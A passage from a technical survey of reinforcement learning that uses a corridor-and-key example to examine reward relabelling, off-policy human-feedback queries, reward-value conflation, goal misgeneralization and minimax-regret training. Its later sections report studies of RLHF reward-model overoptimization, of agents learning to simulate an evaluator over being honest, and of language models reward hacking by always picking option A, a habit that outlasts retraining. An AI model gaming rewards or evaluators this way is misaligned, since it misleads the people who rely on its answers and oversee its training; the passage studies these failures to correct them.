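The remaining harm depended on replacing almost all the requested preferences. On one hopping task, relabelling half the transitions did no damage, but relabelling all of them ruined performance. Mixing one part achieved preference with three parts requested preference restored 16 of the 19 harmed combinations and cut the neglected share of the range from 69% to 6%. Shianifar and colleagues kept the original preferences in their training data, which may explain part of their success. It does not explain the humanoid result, because Bonin and colleagues found no effect on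 that robot, though they trained for half as many steps.

In the corridor, an agent that always fetches the key always gets the treasure, so full hindsight relabelling would train it only on preferences that favour the treasure. If the designers later gave more weight to the exit, the agent would have no reliable values to use. Relabelling every record with the current reward function avoids this failure, because the labels do not depend on what the agent achieved.

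### What relabelling leaves uncorrected

Relabelling changes the reward in a record but not the next state. Suppose that, before change B, the agent tried to walk straight to the locked door and ended up back at the entrance with a reward of 0. Relabelling correctly leaves the 0 unchanged. But an agent that replays this record values the direct walk at 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, below the 8.1 for fetching the key, although the walk is now worth 9. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that experience can be replayed with new goals because a goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment works. Change B alters how the environment works, so the agent has to replace the record, for example by using a buffer that discards old transitions near new ones.

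The reward model can also be out of date. Lee et al. and Ibarz et al. both kept every human judgement for further training. If the corridor's teacher had preferred the treasure to the exit 100 times before change A, the model would need more than 100 opposite judgements before it scored the treasure below the exit. Until then, relabelling would apply the outdated reward to the whole buffer.

Even with up-to-date judgements, the model can add the same constant to every reward without changing comparisons between clips of equal length, but the constant can change the agent's choices. If the model adds 1 to each step's reward under change A, leaving is worth 3, while the three-step route through the key room is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. The agent would keep fetching the key because the longer route collects the constant more often. Ibarz and colleagues removed this difference by hiding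 the ends of episodes from their agent, so that every choice collects the constant for equally long.

Relabelling can rescore only the experience in the buffer. If the agent has always fetched the key, the buffer has no record of what happens when it leaves instead. Relabelling lowers the value of fetching the key to 0.81, but if the untried exit still has its starting value of 0, the agent keeps fetching the key. Ibarz and colleagues met a severe form of this problem in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where their agent made no progress from preferences alone. It learned to play after they added human demonstrations, which showed it parts of the game it had not reached, although the demonstrations also trained its policy directly. Without such demonstrations, the missing alternatives have to be judged separately.

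## Querying the reward model on states the policy does not visit

If the corridor agent always fetches the key, its teacher never judges a clip of it leaving. The reward model still predicts a reward for the exit, but it has no evidence about the exit, so the prediction depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. The exit's true reward is 2. Under change A, fetching the key is now worth 0.81, so the agent leaves if the model predicts a reward of 1 for the exit, but keeps to its old route if the model predicts 0.5.

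*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses what happens when a policy moves away from the behaviour that people judged. Even with unlimited data on the old behaviour, a reward model fitted to it is generally not the best available model for the new behaviour, because a network too limited to represent human judgement perfectly fits best where it has the most data. In a small demonstration, a policy picked points on a plane and a tiny reward network learned from its early picks. As the policy moved, the network ranked the new points less accurately, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

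With off-policy queries, researchers ask people to judge behaviour that the current policy would not produce. They generate hypothetical clips, select the most useful ones, collect judgements and retrain the reward model. Methods differ mainly in how they select the clips.

### Judging imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, which works as follows:

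1. The agent moves at random, without human feedback, and learns a model of where episodes start and where actions lead.
2. An optimizer uses this model to compose clips of behaviour that need never have happened.
3. A person labels every step in a clip as good, neutral or unsafe, and each label has a fixed reward.
4. Several reward networks train on all the labels so far, and the process returns to step 2 until the person is satisfied.

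In step 2, the optimizer looks for the clip τ that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where J measures how useful a judgement of the clip should be, p is the clip's probability under the learned model, and λ sets how realistic the clip has to be. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J. One favours clips on which the reward networks disagree. Another favours high predicted reward, to expose states that the model scores too highly, and another favours low predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe states. The last favours clips far from anything already labelled, which helps when the networks agree only because they have all seen the same narrow data.

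In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. It started in a corner far from the trap during training and close to the trap during testing. Reward models trained on the agent's own behaviour recognized none of the unsafe states, and agents using them failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The high-reward clips also exposed a false end. The demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, so the early reward model predicted even more reward beyond it. The optimizer composed clips of that area, and the simulated user labelled them neutral.

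The test favoured ReQueST because the researchers wrote the movement model by hand and chose a new starting point that the old data did not cover. When the agent started from the same place as in training, ReQueST did no better than the ordinary method, and sometimes worse. Judgements of the exit are similarly useless while the treasure is worth 10. Off-policy queries like these help only if the old means later fails.

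The best setting for λ depended on the task. The navigation task needed unrealistic clips, because the agent could not have reached the trap in one step from its starting point. In a car-racing game, where people would struggle to interpret impossible images, clips that obeyed the learned model worked best. Under change B, an unrealistic clip could show the agent walking through the door without a key, and a person could judge the outcome, but the agent would not learn from that judgement that the door is now open. Reward queries can correct an agent's estimate of its ends, but the agent has to learn about new routes another way.

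A later test of ReQueST used real people and a first-person 3D world. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the method trained a competent agent with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than a standard algorithm. People supplied 160 hours of safe exploration for the world model but only 10 hours of reward judgements. If that ratio is typical, most of the human work goes into collecting data for the world model that generates the hypothetical clips.

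### Questions that could change the policy

A judgement can improve the reward model without affecting any decision. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can make only four moves, and two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tried to learn every reward equally well would ask four questions instead of two.

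Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. It draws several reward functions from this distribution and trains a policy for each, which gives a set of candidate policies. It then picks the two candidates π₁ and π₂ whose difference in return is most uncertain, and chooses the query q whose answer y should say most about that difference:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q\, I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\,(q,y)\big)$$

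Here G is a policy's return and I is the expected gain in information.

In the corridor, the two candidate policies are to fetch the key and to leave. Their returns differ by 0.81 times the treasure's reward minus the exit's reward. Suppose the two reward estimates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 2. The treasure contributes 0.81² × 4 = 2.6 to the variance of the difference, and the exit contributes 4. An exact answer about the exit removes more uncertainty, so the method queries the exit's reward first. A reward for standing at the entrance would cancel out, because both policies start there.

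The calculation fails if the model is wrongly confident. Suppose it predicts 0 for the exit with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Asking about the exit then appears to remove 0.01 of variance, although the true answer of 2 would change the agent's decision under change A. Worse, if every sampled reward function favours the key, no candidate policy leaves and the method has no pair of policies to compare.

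Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to move along a passage and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated 20 clips. The table shows regret, the return lost compared with a policy trained on the true reward.

| Way of choosing queries | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most informative about rewards in general | 13.3 | 17.2 |
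| Information-directed, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Information-directed, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Achieving this gain took about 40 hours per full run, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. Updating the candidates only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one, but increased regret. A neural-network version learned faster on average across eight standard control tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons, but did worse than random selection on a few of them. It took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, four times as long as the alternatives.

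On the passage task, the method found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward model overall. This is efficient while the environment stays the same, but if a shortcut opened past the pear, the robot would have learned nothing about the reward for pears. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a method designed for one environment may not produce a reward model that generalizes well, and suggest choosing queries over a distribution of environments instead. For revaluation, the candidate policies should include some that would make sense if the current means stopped working.

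### Reward models that follow a language model

The same mismatch arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model is the policy and each response is an action. Developers usually train the reward model on comparisons of responses from an early version of the policy. As training continues, the policy can find responses that score well but that people don't like, a problem called overoptimization. Researchers have recently tried several ways of updating the reward model as the policy changes.

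Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons. They retrain the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and give each comparison the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a^+\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^+\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a^-\mid s)}$$

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses to prompt s. Comparisons that the current policy would be likelier to produce count for more. On a summarization task, a model with a billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three rounds, up from 62.9% with standard training. A larger reward model stood in for human judges.

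The weights probably explain only part of this gain. Because raw weights vary widely, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times likelier would count at most 1.4% more. They also changed the penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model, measuring distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original policy. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting also works only with comparisons already in the data, so it cannot make up for having none that includes the corridor's exit.

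Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected new comparisons from the latest policy in each of four rounds, again using a larger reward model in place of people. This reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it, and the gains faded after three rounds. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds worked best. But the larger model's standards never changed, so old comparisons stayed valid. After a change like A, the old comparisons would still contain the old preference for the treasure.

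Wolf and colleagues also found that overoptimized policies were hard to recover. Restarting each round from the original model was most reliable, while continuing from the last policy left performance poor even with a newer reward model.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, refresh the reward model at every training step. They feed it the policy's internal activations and retrain only a small part of it, which keeps the extra computation low. Their method raised win rates on a standard chat benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%. The retraining uses no new human judgements, however. For each prompt, they train the reward model to prefer the response it already scores highest over the one it scores lowest. If a reward model wrongly scored the key above the exit, this training would tend to widen the gap.

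All of these methods keep the reward model useful on the states the policy is moving toward. None deliberately collects human judgments of options the policy has abandoned, so a language model that habitually uses one means could go through many reward model refreshes without anyone judging the alternative.

### When the reward model records a means as an end

Off-policy queries rely on the assumption that people's answers describe their ends. In experiments by Reddy and colleagues and by Lindner and colleagues, simulated users answered from the true reward, so it held by design. Real people may prefer a clip because of what they expect to happen next. Suppose a teacher compares a clip that ends with the agent holding the key to one that ends with the agent empty-handed at the entrance. Neither clip contains any reward, but the teacher would sensibly prefer the first. A reward model trained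 on that choice can learn that holding the key is good in itself.

Marklund and colleagues call this the conflation of reward and value. They judge policies by average reward per step, without discounting. The value V* of a state is then the extra total reward that an optimal agent can expect from starting there, compared with earning the optimal average on every step. A learned reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with V* if, for some positive c and some constant k,

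$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

with β above 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k only rescale and shift the rewards, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. The degree of conflation is β. At 0.05, the learned reward is 95% reward and 5% value.

Their example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1 and a terminal goal with a large reward M. In the common state and at the instrumental goal, the agent can stay or move. Moving from the common state succeeds with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent stays there. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state.

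Take ε = 0.01 and M = 103. An agent that always moves waits 100 steps on average in the common state, then receives rewards of −1 and 103. Its total reward is 102 over 102 steps, an average of 1 per step, the best possible. The values are 0 for the common state, 100 for the instrumental goal and 102 for the terminal goal. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal receives −1 on every step, the worst possible average. The table shows which behaviour the learned reward favours.

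| Degree of conflation | Learned reward at the instrumental goal | Learned average for always moving | Learned average for staying there | True average of the favoured policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.00 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 4.05 | 1.05 | 4.05 | −1 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.98 | 100 | −1 |

The switch happens at a conflation of about 2%. At 5%, the learned reward for the terminal goal is still 102.95, about 25 times the 4.05 for the instrumental goal. But the agent can collect the smaller reward on every step by staying, while it can reach the terminal goal only once in 102 steps.

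Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any degree of conflation β, however slight, if ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For a conflation of 5%, that means an M above 3,600, but the table shows that 103 can be enough.

They also prove that standard preference learning can produce complete conflation. Suppose people compare two one-step clips that begin in the same state s₀ and end in s₁ or s₁′, and they judge each by its reward so far plus the value of its last state. The starting reward cancels, so the probability of preferring s₁ is

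$$\sigma\big(r(s_0)+V(s_1)-r(s_0)-V(s_1')\big)=\sigma\big(V(s_1)-V(s_1')\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, the same conversion from scores to probabilities that PEBBLE uses. The standard method assumes that people add up rewards alone, so it fits the same choices with σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′)). With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, r̂ therefore equals V plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, an agent trained on this reward gets the worst possible average whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value.

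The result requires an environment where the high-reward state is hard to revisit and a state with high value but low reward is easy to occupy. Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to cross a ladder to reach a key, one agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, an agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Both behaviours are consistent with the agents being rewarded for progress towards an end, although the learned rewards may have had other faults.

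The theorem on slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say real reward models are unlikely to fit their exact definition. The theorem shows how sensitive an agent can be to a small error of this kind, but not how often real environments have the two features.

### Separating reward from anticipation

One reply is to change the assumption about how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score a clip by its rewards plus the future reward that the person expects from its last state:

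$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Training then fits two functions to the choices, r for the person's ends and V for their expectations, and the agent pursues only r. Training can separate the two because a state in the middle of a clip adds only its reward, while the same state at the end adds its expected future. If a person wrongly thinks the key opens a second treasure, V will be high for the key room, but r can still be accurate.

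Marklund and Van Roy derive this by assuming that some reward function describes what the person wants over unlimited time, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the whole future they imagine following from it. They also assume that the person imagines every future with the same policy and the same workings of the environment, and that the starting point has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs in the imagined future. Under these assumptions, if a pair of r and V reproduces all the person's preferences between clips, the reward function r matches the person's ends.

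They tested the method on a 25-square grid with two simulated people who wanted the same thing. One knew that walls were solid, while the other thought the agent could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Larger differences in expected value slowed learning further.

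An error of a tenth of the range may be too large. In the three-state example with M = 103, an error of about 2% of the range at the instrumental goal is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues suspect that perfect separation may be too difficult.

Learning is faster if both clips end in the same state, because the person's expectations about what happens next then cancel. Off-policy queries could supply such pairs. One hypothetical clip could show the agent fetching the key and then taking the treasure, and another could show it walking through an open door to the same treasure. If the person doesn't care whether the agent ends up holding a key, a preference for the first clip would be evidence that fetching the key matters in itself, and indifference would suggest that it doesn't.

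The reply still depends on how people choose. Some may judge each action against the best one available. If they also misunderstand the environment, the method learns a reward that contains their mistake. The assumption of fixed expectations is a particular problem for revaluation, because someone who compares clips before and after the door opens has different expectations each time. A single V cannot fit both sets of choices, and part of the mismatch may end up in r.

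### Recomputing values from a conflated reward

Suppose the corridor's reward model has learned from people's earlier choices to give 1.5 for picking up the key. Under change A, the model correctly lowers the treasure to 1. Exact planning then values fetching the key at 1.5 + 0.81 = 2.31, so the agent still prefers it to leaving, which is worth 2. Under change B, the treasure is worth 10 and the agent knows the door is open. Fetching the key is worth 1.5 + 8.1 = 9.6, while walking directly to the treasure is worth 9. In both cases, the agent fetches a key that serves no purpose.

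Value iteration from scratch produces exactly these numbers, and Dyna and prioritized sweeping converge on them. Relabelling writes the 1.5 into every stored record of picking up the key. Methods that recompute values more accurately preserve the means more faithfully.

More experience doesn't help either, because the agent receives 1.5 from the reward model on every trip and finds no error to correct. The 1.5 began as people's estimate of what the key would lead to, so in that sense it is a cached value. Because it is stored as reward, only a change to the reward model can remove it.

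## Retraining in environments where the means no longer pays

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. Suppose every corridor in training has a locked door with a treasure worth 10 behind it. An agent that wants the treasure will fetch the key, and so will an agent that wants to carry a key through the door, whatever lies behind it. Both earn a discounted reward of 8.1 on every visit, so training on that reward favors neither agent. Designers can separate the two goals by adding corridors where the goals lead to different actions, such as ones with a treasure worth 1 or a door that is already open.

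Dyna, relabelling and similar methods correct stored values after something has changed. Training on varied corridors aims to produce a policy that already responds to the facts that make a means useful, so that it drops the means when those facts change.

### The coin and the keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in deep reinforcement learning. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a proxy goal instead of the intended one. The proxy goal calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but not in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which developers give the system a flawed stand-in for the goal they intend.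 A reward model that rewards picking up the key is misspecified, whereas goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is right in every training example.

The best-known experiment in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and is rewarded for getting past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. The result was consistent across ten training runs. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further.

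Retraining has to add enough variety to stop the agent from relying on the means. In a maze task, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

The keys-and-chests task is the closest to the corridor. Each chest takes one key to open, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, so half the keys were useless. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although this delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

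An agent that chases pictures of keys, which cannot open chests, still may not want keys for their own sake. Every key in training led to a chest, so the network may have stored a high value for anything that looked like a key. Because the agents did not learn during the test, the experiment cannot show whether further experience would have corrected that value. If an agent stops learning when training ends, it will keep chasing the pictures under either explanation.

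Langosco and colleagues count a policy as misgeneralizing if it earns little reward in the new environment and its path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal than by an unoptimized policy. In a small grid, this test put the probability of goal pursuit at 99.99% for an agent that walked to the goal's old position and 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation soon becomes impractical as environments get larger.

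### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse how often the proxy goal and the true goal must favour different behaviour during training. They call each version of the environment a level. In a non-distinguishing level, such as the original corridor, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, such as a corridor with a treasure of 1, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best result under the true goal by more than a set amount C.

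Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. It scales returns to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels and ε the tolerance, meaning how far below the best possible average the final policy may fall. If α is no greater than ε, some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy goal in every level. The proof adds up what such a policy can lose:

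$$V^{*} - V^{\text{proxy}} \le (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha\cdot 1 = \alpha \le \varepsilon$$

The policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others. Suppose 1% of levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is also 1%. Even if the policy earns 0 in every distinguishing level, where the best policy earns 1, its average is only 0.01 below the best policy's, so training can stop there. If all the levels after training are distinguishing, the policy will earn nothing.

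The corridor is less extreme. With a treasure of 1, fetching the key earns 0.81 instead of 2, a loss of 1.19, or 0.147 when divided by the highest return, 8.1. If 1% of training corridors have a treasure of 1, an agent that always fetches the key has an average scaled loss of only 0.0015. A 1% tolerance would rule out that agent only if such corridors made up more than 6.8% of training. After change A, the same agent would lose 60% of what it could have earned.

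The theorem shows only that ordinary training can leave the proxy goal in place. Which goal an agent learns also depends on what is easy for its network to learn. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels helped considerably.

### Minimax regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for the worst mix of levels instead of the average one. The measure is regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level θ and the return of the agent's policy π:

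$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Under the minimax regret objective, an adversary chooses the mix of levels with the highest expected regret, and the agent learns to make that maximum as small as possible. A policy that acts optimally in every level has zero regret, so if training comes within ε of that ideal, the agent's expected regret is at most ε in every level and in any mix of levels it meets later. This bound is the second theorem, and it holds however rare the distinguishing levels are in the original training mix.

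In the corridor, the adversary would choose only corridors with a treasure of 1. An agent that always fetched the key would then have a regret of 0.147, far above a tolerance of 0.01. The guarantee would still allow the agent to fetch the key occasionally, because doing so on 6.8% of its visits to such corridors would keep it within the tolerance.

Regret also reveals change B. A Q-learning agent has no error to correct because fetching the key still earns the expected 8.1, but walking through the open door would earn 9, so the regret is 0.9.

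An adversary that minimized return would do worse than one that maximized regret. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces the use of regret to PAIRED, a 2020 method whose adversary maximized regret to avoid producing impossible levels. No policy can succeed in an impossible level, so every policy has zero regret there. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimized return, mazes with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of its levels in most runs, and the resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

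In practice, the adversary is a search procedure that runs alongside training:

1. It samples new levels from the ordinary training mix and estimates the current policy's regret in each.
2. It keeps the levels with the highest regret in a buffer, which held 4,096 levels in these experiments.
3. The agent trains on levels from the buffer, and the procedure updates their regret estimates.
4. In the more advanced version, the procedure also makes random edits to these levels and keeps any edited versions with high regret.

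Robust prioritized level replay, the version without edits, can repeat a rare level many times, but only after sampling it at least once. ACCEL, the version with edits, can turn one useful level into many similar ones.

Regret is hard to estimate because it requires knowing the best possible return. A practical estimate instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. Under change B, this estimate can miss the problem. If the agent has only fetched the key, its best and current returns in that corridor are both 8.1, so the estimated regret is zero.

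### Results in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with these adversaries in three tasks on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried shares of zero and 100%. Their main test used only distinguishing levels. The table shows the approximate share at which ordinary training learned the intended goal.

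| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels but pursued the proxy goal in the others. The thresholds depend on the task's design. In the dish task, for example, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once, to favor the proxy goal. When they encoded the dish's position only once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares.

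The adversaries lowered the thresholds. With the cheese in the corner, all of them succeeded at a share of 1%, and some at lower shares. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000.

The other combinations failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. Level replay with the practical regret estimate was generally the weakest. In keys and chests, ACCEL with that estimate did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels there had ten keys and only three chests, so an agent seldom achieved a high return by chance. The estimate therefore underestimated regret on these levels, and ACCEL's edits seem to have made the problem worse. This result matters for revaluation because keys and chests is the task in which the proxy goal includes a means.

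Maps of performance by cheese position showed that even some successful agents failed to reach the cheese when it was on individual squares.

Longer ordinary training was only a partial substitute for the adversarial methods. In the dish task at a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

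The adversarial methods took about twice as long to run, at 80 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 40 in the two cheese tasks, and 110 minutes instead of 60 in keys and chests. The extra time was spent playing levels just to estimate regret. Calculating regret exactly also required a program to solve each level, which in keys and chests meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests. If designers could solve every level of a realistic task this way, they would have little need to train an agent on it.

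Better estimates may reduce this problem. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that existing estimates miss challenging levels, and that this gets worse as environments grow. Their new estimate consistently outperformed existing methods when combined with a generator that builds levels dynamically. They aimed for general performance in new levels, so the effect on proxy goals is still unknown.

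### What the added levels must provide

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can produce. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. The corridor's designers would therefore have to let the adversary produce levels with treasures of different sizes and levels with open doors. If they varied only the treasure, the agent could learn to leave when the treasure is small and still fetch the key when the door is open.

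The adversarial methods don't require knowing the proxy goal in advance or reproducing every later situation. In some further runs, agents trained with these methods learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze, even though it had been only near the corner during training.

The agent must also be able to see which level it is in, as the second theorem assumes. Suppose the corridor agent cannot see the size of the treasure from the entrance. Leaving gives a regret of 6.1 if the treasure is worth 10, and fetching the key gives a regret of 1.19 if the treasure is worth 1. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret then fetches the key 84% of the time, for an expected regret of about 1 in either case. If the treasure falls to 1 permanently, the agent will keep fetching the key at that rate until it remembers what it found or revises its values. Varied training therefore cannot replace revaluation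 when the agent cannot see the change as it chooses.

Third, the reward must be correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this but note that it may fail in unusual cases. If the reward model gives 1.5 for picking up the key, an agent that correctly leaves when the treasure is worth 1 has an apparent regret of 2.31 − 2 = 0.31. The adversary would therefore select these corridors, which would train the agent to fetch the key.

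*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of learning to be honest, even if every evaluation during training is correct. Extra levels with the same evaluator can't separate these two goals, because wherever the evaluator is wrong, the reward is wrong too.

A useless means can survive retraining if it barely lowers the return. The maze experiments used a discount factor of 0.999, at which a detour of ten steps lowers the value of a later reward by just under 1%. With a tolerance of 1%, neither ordinary nor minimax-regret training has to remove such a detour. The detour is harmless if it only wastes time, but the means may have other drawbacks that the reward leaves out.

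### Whether later training removes an earlier goal

Designers may discover a proxy goal only after training and then add a second stage to correct it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents retain from the first stage. Their agents learned to reach objects in small mazes, where each object had a colour and a shape. The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, then retrained copies of every agent on each of eight red or black objects. This gave 108 agents, 96 of which had two stages of training.

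The researchers tested each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training, and ran each agent for 100 episodes per pair. The choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in nearly 90% of held-out pairs.

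The agents kept values they had learned in the first stage. One that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents never trained on it.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal in the second stage. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more strongly, but valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could reach the new goal largely by following its existing preference for red, so it had less reason to learn about the shape. Brown and Young relate this to networks' declining ability to learn from new data.

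Their mathematical model of these effects treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. In a simplified version, where all features are equally easy to learn, training on an object raises or lowers its features equally until the object reaches a target value T:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{T - \phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Here w lists the feature values and φ marks the object's two features with a 1. The table shows the result for a target of 4, starting from zero.

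| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, the old goal is worth 4, as much as the new one. In the third row, the red diamond is worth 5 and the red cross only 4, so the agent would tend to choose its old goal over the one it learned last.

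The full model also estimates how strongly the network responds to each feature. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It identified the preferred object in 88% of clear cases. A version that used only the last training stage was correct in 77%, which is good evidence that earlier training matters. A version that used both stages but not their order was correct in 87%, so order made little difference overall.

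These results do not show that an old goal survives retraining that contradicts it. The second stage of training for the 108 agents contained only the new object, so the agents never went to the old one and found that it no longer gave reward. One would expect the old goal to persist in that case, just as a corridor agent has no reason to revise the value it places on keys when it trains somewhere without them.

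According to the model, retraining should work better if the key stays in view in corridors where it is useless. When an unrewarded object is present, each update includes a term that lowers the value of that object's features in proportion to how often the agent chooses it. This pressure fades as the agent stops choosing the key, so some of the key's value may remain. Brown and Young left the agents trained with unrewarded objects out of their analysis of persistence, and they trained each agent only once, with one type of network in one kind of maze.

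### Retraining language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar test on ten language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, and trained the models on them by reinforcement learning. Only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then retrained the models for 200 steps with the answers shuffled, so that choosing A usually failed.

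Some models learned to choose A almost every time. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, chose it on about 99% of new problems after the first stage and got 26% right. A copy that trained on shuffled answers from the start got 67% right. The models could often still solve the problems. In 66% of cases, the 3-billion-parameter version's written reasoning supported the correct answer, but the model chose a wrong option. The largest Qwen models kept high accuracy and seldom defaulted to A.

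Retraining reduced the mismatch between reasoning and answer from 66% to below 1% in the 3-billion-parameter model, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept much of its habit, especially outside mathematics.

| Test of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Shuffled from the start | Always A | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning but wrong option, in mathematics | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Chooses A on 50 questions from other subjects | 24–32% | 72–80% | About 84% in two of three runs |
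| Chooses a harmful career listed as option A | 4% | 84% | 70% |

The tests outside mathematics were small, and the last used a single question, but they show why designers should check for an old habit in areas that retraining did not cover. Retraining used only mathematics problems, so it never included a case where choosing A failed on another subject. A broader or longer second stage might have removed more of the habit.

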